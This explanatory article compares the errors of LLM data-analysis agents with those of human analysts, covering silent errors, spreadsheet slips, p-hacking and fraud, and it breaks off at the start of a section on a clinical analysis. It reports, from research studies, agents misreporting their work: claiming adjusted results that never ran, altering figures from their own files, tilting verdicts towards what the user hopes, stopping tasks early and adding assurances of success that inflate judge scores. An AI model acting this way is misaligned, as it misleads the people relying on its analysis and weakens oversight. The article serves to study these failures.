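# How large language models fail at data analysis, and how their errors differ from those of human analysts

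## What a language model does when it analyses data, and what can go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer a question or, given a description of a data file, write code to analyse the file. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind. A model on its own only emits text, as ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* puts it, so a separate program, called the harness, runs the model's code and adds the output to the text that the model then continues. A model that uses tools in this way is called an agent. Agents now open files, clean the data, run regressions and write up the findings, work that until recently required a person with statistical training.

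Many of the mistakes language models make when analysing data would be familiar to anyone who has taught statistics, such as choosing an unsuitable test or misreading a column. Others are stranger, such as when an agent reports the result of a test that never ran. Knowing how a model gets from the question to the report helps to distinguish the two kinds.

### From the request to the report

In this invented example, a hospital has a file of 1,200 admissions. For 600 of them, it used a new discharge programme, in which a nurse phones the patient during the first week at home. For the rest, it used its usual discharge process. A manager asks an agent to find out whether the programme lowered readmissions within 30 days, adjusting for age and severity of illness, and to repeat the comparison for each of the eight wards.

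The request leaves some choices open, such as whether a planned return for chemotherapy counts as a readmission. The agent then inspects the file. The model writes a few lines of code to list the columns and print the first rows, and the harness runs them and adds the output to the text. The column for the date of readmission is mostly blank. A blank could mean that the patient stayed at home or that nobody followed up with the patient, and unless the file comes with notes, the model has to choose one interpretation. It then chooses a method and writes the code, and the harness runs it and returns a table, a number, a plot or an error message. The model reads this and writes either more code or the report.

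*DSAEval* (2026), a set of 641 test problems in data science, uses this loop with little added. At each turn, the model writes some reasoning and some code, based on the question, the history so far and the latest output. Variables from earlier turns stay in memory. After up to 20 turns, the result is a notebook with all the code and a written report. The trace is the record of the code, the outputs and any reasoning text, and a run is one complete attempt from a fresh start.

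An agent can go wrong at any of these steps, and which one depends a good deal on the test. *CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a file system with 980 files on average, many of them on the same topic, and the agents had to find the relevant ones before they could start the analysis. The best agent in the comparison, which included OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, answered 61.1% of the questions correctly. The researchers had revised the questions until current models found them hard, so the score doesn't estimate performance on everyday work. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), the agents that failed had usually picked the right data but then planned or coded the calculation badly. One wrote a search pattern to extract the year of publication from a book's description, and the pattern matched part of the ISBN. GPT-5 sorted the 196 failed runs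 into categories that two of the researchers had drawn up, so this breakdown of the errors depends on GPT-5 having sorted them well.

Agents catch some of their own mistakes. OpenAI's *Inside our in house data agent* describes one that tries again when an intermediate result looks wrong, for example when a faulty filter leaves zero rows. But if a filter wrongly drops a third of the rows, the remaining table looks normal, and nothing prompts the agent to try again. A mistake like this, which produces no error message and leaves a plausible result, is a silent error.

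### The computer calculates, the model chooses and reports

When a language model analyses data by running code, the computer does the arithmetic reliably, and the model chooses what to calculate and describes the result. In a 2025 talk, Joe Cheng, chief technology officer of the software company Posit, showed that GPT-4.1, then a current OpenAI model, could miscount lists of random numbers when it was not allowed to use code. It gave the right length for lists of 10, 100 and 1,000 numbers, but answered 1,000 for a list of 10,000 and 100 for a list of 103. Newer models may count better, but a single line of Python counts all these lists correctly, and a model can easily write that line.

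Cheng's team had therefore built a dashboard in which the model writes only a database query. Ordinary software runs the query and draws the charts, and the query stays on the screen for the user to read. But the model still chooses the query. A listener asked whether the model, told to show bird sightings from six in the morning until noon, had stopped at eleven. Cheng had already refreshed the window and could not check.

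Running code does not prevent errors in the last step, when the model turns the output into prose. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) had agents operate a chemistry simulator that always returns the same output for the same input. They re-ran all 11,007 of the agents' simulator calls to establish, for each run, whether the agent had computed the right value, seen it, and answered with it. In one run, GPT-5.1 had a computed acidity of 2.75065 in its text and had to choose from options that included 2.750 and 2.751. It chose 2.750, cutting off the extra digits instead of rounding. This kind of choice came up repeatedly when the harness delivered the simulator's report as a file that the agent had to open. The simulator had computed the right value every time, but GPT-5.2 chose the cut-off number in 26 of 35 cases, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, and Claude Sonnet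 4.6 in 1 of 35.

A model can also attach a correct number to the wrong thing. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 256 numerical claims in 18 papers that research agents had written. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run.

Conversely, an agent can faithfully report a result that is wrong. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke the tools of four agents to test how they would respond. In one run, a tool returned only half of the rows in a table. The agent correctly added up the rows it had received and reported total revenue of 32,000, but the true total was 48,750. The researchers could see the error because they had built the data themselves and so had the ground truth, or correct answer, to compare it with.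 A manager with a real file has no ground truth to check the agent's total against.

### How the model produces its sentences

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes how probable every possible next token is, given all the text so far, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, which is one reason two runs on the same file can differ. If the text so far contains an output of 15.0%, the model is very likely to write 15.0% after "the readmission rate was". But it does not fetch the figure from a cell as a spreadsheet does, and other things, including its training text, also affect what it writes. If most articles in that text report that discharge programmes work, the model is somewhat more likely to write that the programme being analysed works.

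Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Two further kinds of training matter for data analysis. In training on human ratings, people compare answers and mark the better one, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. Raters like correct answers, but they also like clear, complete and agreeable ones, and they cannot always tell whether an answer that reads well is correct. In training on checkable outcomes, the model attempts tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that must pass tests, and developers reinforce whatever led to a pass. The program marks the result and may not check whether the model described its work truthfully.

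In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that current rewards for coding agents may favour correct code and answers that sound finished, while honest reporting is harder to measure. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model that learned to imitate the environment in which agents work began adding assurances of success to its outputs. Its scores from an automatic judge rose without any gain in accuracy. Training is therefore a plausible source of bad reports, but this doesn't establish that it causes the ones people see in data analysis.

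### A sound answer for the hospital

In the invented file, 90 of the 600 patients in the programme came back within 30 days (15%), compared with 108 of the 600 others (18%). The estimate, or best single figure for the effect, is therefore a drop of 3 percentage points. Its standard error is 2.1 points, which is roughly how far such an estimate would typically stray by chance if the hospital repeated the exercise with new patients. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the programme had no effect. Here it is about 0.16, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The patients in the programme were a little younger than the rest. Adjusting for age and severity shrinks the drop to 2.1 points, with the same standard error, and raises the p-value to about 0.32.

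Someone else might have left out the planned returns, or grouped the ages differently, and got slightly different numbers. A specification is a full set of such choices (the sample, the variables, the statistical model and the method of calculating uncertainty). *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how the budgets of low-budget horror films relate to their ratings, but the question does not define "low-budget". A cut-off of one million dollars gives a correlation of −0.1259, and another cut-off gives a different correlation. An agent that does not ask which cut-off to use has to pick one itself.

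A sound report to the hospital manager would give the adjusted drop of 2.1 points and explain that the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 6 points to a rise of about 2. It would include all eight wards, with a warning that 150 admissions per ward give a standard error of around 6 points, which is far too large to compare one ward with another. It would also mention that nobody assigned patients to the programme at random, so even a clear difference might have another cause. It would conclude that this file does not show whether the programme lowered readmissions.

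### Four failures on the same file

Hallucination, lying, sycophancy and laziness are words for what people do or experience, and most of them imply a motive that nobody can observe in a model. Each can still be defined using only what an observer can see.

A hallucination is a reported fact, number or pattern that has no basis in the data or the output, where nothing in the trace suggests that the model had registered the truth. When analysing the hospital file, the model might write that the programme helped patients over 75 the most, although the trace contains no code that separates patients by age.

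The observable part of lying is a false report, a statement about the work or its result that contradicts the model's own trace. For example, a model might write that a finding held after adjustment for age and severity, even though the trace contains an error message from the adjusted regression, which never produced a result. Whether to call this "lying" is a separate question. Yang and colleagues used a somewhat broader test for coding agents. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records could establish, and they found at least one such claim in 162 of 435 reports.

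A model is sycophantic when it shifts its analysis or verdict towards what the user seems to want, though the evidence is the same. If the manager mentions that the board hopes to extend the programme, the agent may run the same code and get the same 2.1 points, but now conclude that the programme reduced readmissions. A single trace may not be enough to recognise this. The observer needs to compare it with runs in which the manager did not mention the board, preferably several, because verdicts also vary randomly between runs.

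Laziness means doing less of a task than the user asked for when the agent could have done the rest. For example, the manager asks for an analysis of eight wards, and the agent analyses three and stops, even though the other five are in the same file and it has plenty of turns left. The word describes the behaviour and does not imply that the model was avoiding effort.

One act can be two of these at once. If the agent that stopped after three wards adds that the other five show the same pattern, it has done less than the manager asked and has also reported a pattern with no basis. Real cases can be hard to classify. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which gpt-5-mini estimated the energy use of a small neural network after removing half of its connections. The model reported about 596 picojoules, but the value in its results file was 1191.4, the same as before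 the removal. It had apparently halved the number while writing the report, mentioning an assumption only in passing. The figure resembles a hallucination because the model's code never produced it, but "false report" is the better label because the agent had itself written the contradicting value to the file.

Researchers also differ in how they define these errors. Kaynar and colleagues classify the revenue figure of 32,000 as a fabrication because the agent asserted a wrong value as fact. Under the definitions above, it is a silent error because the number came directly from the rows the agent received. Rates of "fabrication" from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

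### What Posit's developers saw in their own tool

In August 2025 Posit, which makes the RStudio editor for data analysis, released Databot, an assistant for exploring data, as a research preview (Altman, 2025). On the same day Cheng and Altman (2025), in *Databot is not a flotation device*, listed mistakes they had seen it and similar systems make. Databot may call functions that do not exist, get the syntax wrong, run unsuitable tests, misinterpret the results, or report statistics for tests it did not run. It usually cannot tell when its code produces a garbled plot, and it tends to report the expected patterns. Without documentation it may misunderstand what the data represent. Its wrong answers sound as convincing as its correct ones, and it often agrees with the user's assumptions.

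Cheng's talk, from before the release, includes an example of a model describing a trend that its plot did not show. A prototype drew a box plot of basketball scores and commented on a trend towards higher scoring in recent seasons, but the plot had only one box. After Cheng objected, the prototype worked out that the file it had loaded covered a single season and that the other seasons were in a second file. Cheng thought that the trend was probably real and that the model had mentioned it for that reason, but the plot provided no evidence for it.

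Cheng and Altman use "confirmation bias" to mean sycophancy, and "hallucinations" to mean mostly faulty code, which is a narrower sense than the one used above. Their list doesn't include unfinished work, perhaps because Databot works in short steps while the user watches, so it has little opportunity to stop halfway through a long job.

The list does not include counts, so it does not show how common each mistake was. It comes from Posit, which sells data analysis software and has little to gain from advertising its own product's faults, and this makes the list more credible. But Posit also presents the always-visible code in its editor as the answer to models that cannot do open-ended data science without mistakes, so the warning helps to sell that design. R/Medicine's *Coding agents for data tasks* (2026) reports that Databot now has a successor, Posit Assistant. The list dates from August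 2025 and may only partly apply to the newer product.

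## How human analysts make errors

Human analysts point formulas at the wrong cells, copy p-values incorrectly, drop observations that spoil a result and, in rare cases, make up data. Researchers have counted these errors since at least the 1980s, so people who review human work have a rough idea of how often each kind occurs and where to look for it. The counts are much more reliable for accidents than for cheating, because people who cheat have good reason not to admit it in surveys.

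### Slips in spreadsheets

Slips are easy to study in spreadsheets because an experimenter can give people a word problem with a known answer and check every cell. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) brings together 14 such experiments, in which 967 people worked alone. On average, 3.9% of their cells contained an error. Programmers make errors at a similar rate, with faults in between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines in four large collections of code inspections from industry.

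Even an error rate of 3.9% per cell can make a spreadsheet's totals unreliable, because cells depend on one another. If each cell is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and errors don't cancel out, a total that depends on n cells is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.039, this is 63% with 25 cells and 98% with 100. Consistent with this, auditors who spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets in real use found errors in 94% of them.

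It is less clear how many of these errors matter. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, lists an audit by the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand in which 91% of 23 spreadsheets had results that were off by at least 5%. But *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) cites two leading spreadsheet auditors who independently put the share of spreadsheets with a "show stopper" error at about 5%.

Panko calls mistyped numbers quite rare in spreadsheet experiments. In one experiment, 45% of the errors were mistakes of logic (such as a wrong formula), 31% were omissions of something mentioned in the problem, and 23% were mechanical (such as pointing to the wrong cell). But participants in these experiments mostly built spreadsheets of 25 to 50 cells, so the results are weak evidence about the errors of a clerk who types in thousands of forms.

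People are worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, inspectors found about 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet, according to Panko. In one study of experienced developers, fewer than 60% caught even the simplest of 14 errors, and nobody caught them all. People also underestimate their own errors. When experimenters asked students how likely they were to have made a mistake in a spreadsheet, the median answer was 10%, but 86% had made one. The experimenters later asked who thought they were in the 14% who had made no mistakes, and well over half of the class raised their hands.

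Sometimes the software introduces the error and the analyst fails to notice. Excel converts the gene names SEPT2 and MARCH1 to the dates 2 September and 1 March, a problem biologists have known about since 2004. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, searched 35,175 Excel files that accompanied articles in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015, and opened every suspect file to confirm the result. Of the 3,597 articles with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained converted names. In *BMC Bioinformatics*, which had published the original warning, the share was 13.8%. Some of the converted names were in the first few lines of the file, which suggests that nobody had reviewed it properly before publication.

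Geneticists have since renamed some human and mouse genes to stop Excel from converting their names to dates, but *Gene name errors* lists 1,544 names, across 104 taxa, that Excel still converted. *Gene Updater* reports date errors in 28 of 81 files from June 2022 that contained gene names. The files came from journals chosen with the help of a dashboard that tracks these errors, so the rate across all journals may be lower.

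### A slip among choices: Reinhart and Rogoff

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth in advanced countries averaged −0.1% a year when public debt was above 90% of national income, compared with about 3% when it was lower. A US budget plan that the House of Representatives passed in 2013 cited this result as its only evidence on how high public debt affects growth. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce the result from the public data, so they requested and received the working spreadsheet. One formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49. This left out the first five countries alphabetically (Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark), but the resulting average still looked plausible.

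This slip made the spreadsheet famous, but it accounts for little of the result. Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out the first years after the war for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and had given every country the same weight, however many years it had spent above the 90% line. Herndon and colleagues calculated the average with each of these steps alone and in combination:

| Steps included in the calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
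|---|---|
| None: all the data, every year of every country counted equally | 2.2% |
| Wrong row range only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a miscopied figure for New Zealand | −0.1% |

The omitted years and the equal weights distort the result far more together than separately because of New Zealand. Omitting its early years left only one year of high debt in the data, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Weighting countries equally made that one year count as much as Britain's 19 years of moderate growth.

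Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the slip but defended the weighting as conventional. Herndon and colleagues concede that the weighting has some justification, because growth in one year resembles growth in the next and 19 British years are therefore not 19 separate pieces of evidence. They object that Reinhart and Rogoff never made this argument. Either way, most of the difference between 2.2% and −0.1% comes from decisions Reinhart and Rogoff made on purpose.

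### Errors in reported p-values

A psychology paper usually gives a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the amount of data) and a p-value. The first two determine the third, so a program can recompute the p-value without the data. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran one such program, statcheck, on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It extracted about 258,000 results from 16,695 of them. In 49.6% of these 16,695 articles, at least one p-value did not match its test statistic. In 12.9%, at least one error was "gross", meaning the reported and recomputed p-values were on opposite sides of 0.05. Errors of any kind affected 9.7% of individual p-values, and gross errors affected 1.4%. A smaller study, *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in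 Psychological Science*, reports a gross error in about one in five articles.

The program overcounts slightly. In 49 articles that other researchers had checked by hand, it found errors in 7.2% of p-values, while the researchers found them in 4.3%. The rates for gross errors were close (1.0% and 0.9%).

Gross errors were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%), a small difference that was fairly consistent across the journals. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that authors may round p-values down on purpose or double-check a result less carefully when it agrees with their expectations, or that journals may publish more of the accidental errors that produce a significant result. Typos in the test statistic could also contribute. If an author types 1.203 instead of 12.03, the program counts a gross error in favour of significance,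 even though the p-value is correct. The data cannot establish the cause of the difference.

### Choosing the analysis that works

Analysts make many decisions that the question does not settle, such as when to stop collecting data or which observations to exclude. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) call these decisions researcher degrees of freedom in *False-Positive Psychology*. They reviewed about 30 articles on reaction times and found different rules for excluding responses that were too fast. Some articles excluded the fastest 2.5%, and others excluded anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Each rule is defensible, so an analyst can pick whichever gives the best result.

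To measure how much this matters, they generated 15,000 random samples with no effect in them, so that a single test would give a false positive 5% of the time. They then let an imaginary researcher try several analyses and count a success if any was significant:

- With two outcome measures to choose from, or their average, the false-positive rate rose to 9.5%.
- Adding ten observations per group when the first test failed raised it to 7.7%.
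- Optionally controlling for gender raised it to 11.7%.
- Optionally dropping one of three experimental conditions raised it to 12.6%.

A researcher who used all four would find a "significant" effect in 60.7% of samples.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than students who had listened to another song (p = 0.040). The data were real and the calculation was correct. But the short version of the report described only 20 students and two songs, although the experiment had included 34 students and three songs. The researchers had checked for significance after every ten or so participants and had asked about a dozen things, including the father's age, which they controlled for. Without that control, the p-value was 0.33.

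P-hacking means trying specifications until one gives the wanted result, and reporting only that one. Simmons and colleagues think analysts usually do this without intending to deceive, because an analyst who faces an ambiguous choice and wants a significant result will sincerely come to believe that the option that produces it is right. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), they recall that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping measures or participants, which everyone knew was wrong, but only "the way it is wrong to jaywalk."

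For *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) emailed 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States to find out how common this was, and received 2,155 responses. To encourage honesty, they told some respondents that they would give more to a charity of the respondent's choice if a scoring algorithm judged the answers truthful. In this group, 66.5% admitted that they had at some point failed to report all the measures in a study, 58.0% that they had looked at the results before deciding whether to collect more data, and 43.4% that they had decided whether to exclude data after seeing how the exclusion affected the results. Among those who finished the survey, 94.0% admitted to at least one of the ten practices listed.

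These figures count anyone who had done something even once in their career. In a smaller survey of 133 people at a conference, 64% of the admissions were for "once or twice" and 10% for "frequently". Fiedler and Schwarz (2016) surveyed German psychologists using different wording and a different definition of prevalence, and estimated the prevalence of unreported measures at below 10%. So most psychologists had probably done some of these things, but how often is uncertain.

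The problem can arise even when the analyst runs only one test, which makes it harder for reviewers to detect. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that the details of an analysis often depend on the data, even when the analyst had the hypothesis in advance and did not search for a significant result. Suppose the person analysing the hospital file expects the discharge programme to help frail patients. She notices that readmissions fell among patients over 75, takes age as her measure of frailty and runs one test. If readmissions had fallen among the most severely ill instead, she would have used severity. Her p-value is calculated as if she would have run the same test whatever the data looked like, so it understates how easily chance alone could have given her a finding.

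A reviewer who searches the analyst's files for discarded tests will find none. This is partly why Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, dislikes the word "p-hacking". He argues that it unfairly implies bad intent and lets researchers who know they are not cheating conclude that their work is fine.

### Honest disagreement

Even analysts with no stake in the answer can disagree widely. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant effect. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.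 Their prior beliefs and expertise did not readily explain the spread, and Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that such variation may be hard to avoid, even among honest experts.

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study of this kind, in which 161 researchers in 73 teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams found effects in both directions. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a brain imaging study in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one dataset, and no two teams prepared the images in the same way.

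Some of this spread may come from vague questions. Engzell (2023) objects in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that Breznau's teams were testing several hypotheses. The data contained at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, covering jobs, healthcare, pensions, unemployment, redistribution and housing. A team that analyses pensions and a team that analyses housing can get different answers without either being wrong. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer in *Reply to Engzell* that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where a researcher has a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

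Engzell's objection is good, but it does not remove the problem. The question about red cards was much narrower, and the teams still disagreed about whether the effect was statistically significant. A reader of a single report also sees only one team's choices, whether the question was vague or precise.

### Fraud

Estimates of fraud are much less reliable than estimates of slips. In the survey by John and colleagues, 0.6% of psychologists with no special incentive to be honest admitted to falsifying data, compared with 1.7% of those with one. This suggests that some people lie about fraud in ordinary surveys, but both rates are so low that the difference could be chance (p = 0.07; the researchers set the threshold at 0.005 because they were comparing ten practices).

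The same survey also produced an estimate of 9%, about five times as high. To get it, the researchers combined the admission rate with respondents' guesses about how many of their colleagues had falsified data and how many of those would admit it. These guesses could correct for people who stay silent, but they could equally reflect rumour or a few notorious cases. Only 36% of the psychologists responded, and nobody knows whether those who falsify data were more or less likely to respond. We can therefore conclude little more from the survey than that few psychologists admit to falsifying data and that the true rate is probably higher.

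### The regularities that reviewers rely on

Reviewers can't recheck everything, so they tend to rely on a few expectations about where human errors will be. One is that people make more errors when the work is hard or they are tired. The evidence on difficulty is strong. According to Panko, human error studies put the error rate at about one in 200 for flipping a switch and between one in 50 and one in 20 for writing a line of code. Panko's 2016 paper also reproduces a table in which moderately high stress doubles a skilled worker's error rate on step-by-step tasks and multiplies it by five on tasks that require diagnosis and decisions. For novices, the multipliers are four and ten.

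These figures are for stress, not fatigue, so they support that part of the expectation only indirectly. Very low stress also doubles the error rate, so an easy, boring task is not necessarily safe. Error rates barely fall after about six months on the job, and working more carefully reduces them only modestly.

Reviewers also expect errors to favour the result the analyst has an incentive to find, and the evidence supports this. Reporting errors in psychology more often favour significance, and many psychologists admit to practices that make a significant result more likely. A reviewer therefore has reason to check a p-value of 0.04 more closely than one of 0.40. But the many-analysts studies show that results can vary a great deal without any such incentive, so an honest analyst's report may still depend heavily on their choices.

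It is plausible that concern for reputation keeps people from making up data, but the evidence for this is much weaker. John and colleagues asked psychologists who admitted to a practice to rate how defensible it had been, from 0 (not defensible) to 2 (defensible). Failing to report measures averaged 1.84 and falsifying data 0.16, so even those who had falsified data mostly did not defend it. Shame or fear of exposure may therefore hold people back from falsifying data, but the ratings fit equally well if fear of exposure only stops them from confessing. Simmons and colleagues rely on deterrence when they propose requiring authors to state which measures and conditions they used. They argue that someone who would quietly omit a condition would hesitate to write a false statement that could end a career, but they did not test this.

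Finally, reviewers who find one problem in a person's work usually look for more. The survey gives this some support, because psychologists who admitted to a rare practice had usually engaged in the more common ones as well. The pattern was imperfect, scoring 0.80 on a measure for which researchers conventionally require 0.90. It also concerns different practices by the same person, so it does not show that people repeat the same mistake. Reinhart and Rogoff did repeat one in their other dataset, which went back to 1790. Herndon and colleagues found a formula there that covered rows 5 to 19 instead of rows 5 to 24, which left out the same five countries.

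## Analyses that run without an error message and are wrong

An agent that misspells a column name gets an error message and corrects its code, but if it picks the wrong column, it gets a number and usually reports it. Such silent errors can happen without any dishonesty, and they can make up most of an agent's failures. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called DS-STAR, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). It scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those (70%) it delivered a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting any problem.

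DS-STAR repeatedly checks its plan against its code and results, so these errors had passed those checks. Yan and colleagues were promoting a rival system, so they had an interest in finding errors, but the benchmarks' own scoring had already marked the answers wrong. Their count includes some answers based on made-up data, which are hallucinations under the definitions used here.

### The wrong column and the wrong rows

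In Yan and colleagues' classification, the most frequent silent error was using the wrong data or the wrong part of it, which affected 17.6% of the answers DS-STAR delivered. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, the benchmark with the ISBN mistake, includes several examples. An agent looking for English-language books searched for the word "English" in the wrong columns, although the documentation named the right one. Another, asked to list well-reviewed children's books, loaded only 200 reviews and 500 books, a limit nobody had asked for. A third mislabelled patients' gender because its search pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE". In the hospital file, counting the 30 days from admission instead of discharge would be a similar error, and every percentage would still look normal.

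Missing values can also put the wrong rows into a calculation. Survey files often store a refusal or a skipped question as a negative number, so that analysts can recognise it and leave it out. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked small models that can run on a personal computer to prepare data from a long-running survey of young people in England. They then compared the results cell by cell with a version that experienced researchers had prepared. Ministral 3 14B, the weakest model that produced any usable data, coded some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1. Its script ran without warnings, and the variable looked normal.

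This one wrong code changed the findings. In the correct data, people who had been in paid work at 19 had incomes £38.60 lower at 32 than the others, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of £12.20 to £64.20 lower. In the miscoded data, their incomes were £10.60 higher, and the interval included zero. The gap between white and Black African participants grew from £54 to £165, and what had been statistically uncertain now appeared clear. The same model also mishandled missing values for sex, but this barely changed the result because few people ended up in the wrong category, so the size of a coding mistake is a poor guide to its effect.

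The best model, Gemma 4 31B, reproduced the correct result in all six regressions that Nixon and colleagues ran, but it had trouble with missing values. Of the variables it produced, 13.8% failed the accuracy threshold, but only 5.6% failed when the comparison ignored missing values.

### A join that repeats rows

Analysts often need to combine two tables, such as one with a row for each patient and one with a row for each visit. A join does this by matching rows that share an identifier. If a patient has two visits, everything in the patient's row, including the cost of treatment, appears twice in the joined table.

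Suppose a clinic has 100 patients. Thirty of them cost 2,000 each and have two visits, and the other 70 cost 1,000 each and have one visit. The true average cost is

(30 × 2,000 + 70 × 1,000) / 100 = 1,300.

After the join, the table has 130 rows, because 30 patients appear twice. Code that averages the cost column now calculates

(60 × 2,000 + 70 × 1,000) / 130 ≈ 1,462.

This is 12% too high, and the total cost is 46% too high (190,000 instead of 130,000). Neither figure looks wrong. The only sign of the error is the row count, which a report may not mention.

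The average changes here because the expensive patients have more visits. If every patient had two visits, the average would be correct, but the analysis would still treat 100 patients as 200 and understate the uncertainty. In the hospital file, the adjusted drop in readmissions was 2.1 points with a standard error of 2.1. If a join made four copies of every admission, the drop would stay the same, but the calculated standard error would halve to about 1.05. The p-value would fall from 0.32 to just under 0.05, and the agent could report a significant effect without data on any additional patients.

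Yan and colleagues describe an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without a matching condition, so the software paired every entry in the first list with every entry in the second and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. Joins can also lose rows. Another agent lost a whole year of data because it kept only the rows with a match in both tables.

Their own system rejects a merge like the one with the rankings and prompts the agent to specify how the rows should match. With this and other checks, errors in combining or reshaping tables fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%. Errors in choosing the data fell much less, from 17.6% to 15.6%, which makes sense because software can detect that two lists of five have become 25 rows but can't determine which patients a manager meant.

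### A benchmark of messy databases

For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, researchers interviewed six companies building data agents, then wrote 104 questions about 17 public datasets and made the data as messy as company data tends to be. They spread each dataset's tables over at least two of four database systems, changed identifiers so that the same book might be "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another, and hid values such as publication dates in free text. Each question has one correct answer, and a program checks responses against it.

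Each agent tried every question five times. On average, GPT-5.5 was right in 57% of attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. The best agent found the right answer at least once for only 70% of the questions. None of the three answered any patent question correctly in the main test. The patent dates came in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and none of the agents' search patterns covered them all.

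The program accepts a response that contains the right answer even if it also contains wrong ones, so the scores may be slightly too high. But the researchers had damaged the data on purpose, and an agent should do better with a clean file. The agents had received hints about how the data were damaged, but removing these hints changed each agent's score by at most 4 points.

The researchers based their five kinds of failure on 30 failed runs from a single dataset. To check GPT-5's sorting of the 196 wrong answers, they had GPT-5.4 repeat it:

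| Kind of failure | Example | Share according to GPT-5 | Share according to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt | The agent refuses without using any tool | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong plan | The agent averages the books' averages instead of all the reviews | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data | The agent looks in the wrong column | 11% | 13% |
| Wrong implementation | A search for a year matches part of an ISBN | 57% | 44% |
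| Runtime error | The connection to the model fails or times out | Rare, counted separately | Rare, counted separately |

These shares are rough. When one of the researchers sorted 30 runs by hand, GPT-5's labels matched the researcher's exactly in 20 cases, partly in 3 and not at all in 7. The two models also agreed only moderately with each other. For the three main kinds of failure, Cohen's kappa was between 0.42 and 0.46, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Wrong data was the least common of the three in both models' labels, but GPT-5.4 labeled wrong plans and wrong implementations almost equally often, so it is unclear which of those is more common.

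Part of the problem may be that the categories overlap. The researchers give averaging the books' averages as an example of a wrong plan, but in their instructions to the judge they list almost the same mistake, dividing by the number of entities instead of the number of records, as a wrong implementation.

Whether that example is a mistake is also debatable. The question was which decade of publication had the highest average rating, and it didn't specify whether to average over books or over reviews. If one book has a single five-star review and another has 99 reviews that average three stars, the average of the two books is 4.0, while the average of all 100 reviews is 3.02. Reinhart and Rogoff made a similar choice when they gave every country equal weight. The benchmark counts the average of averages as wrong, but an analyst could defend it if the report mentioned it.

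Wrong data is fairly rare in this benchmark but is the most common silent error in Yan and colleagues' audit. However, the two studies define it differently. The benchmark counts the unrequested limit of 200 reviews as a wrong plan, whereas Yan and colleagues' category covers any wrong "scope or selection". Together, their results suggest that agents usually find the right table but then often use the wrong part of it or calculate the wrong thing.

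### Where errors entered a clinical analysis

The database benchmark leaves out questions that need statistical modelling, so it can't show how often agents choose an unsuitable model. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) tests this on a published analysis of 7,802 eyes with a retinal disease, all treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The original researchers had released their data and code, so their result could serve as a reference.

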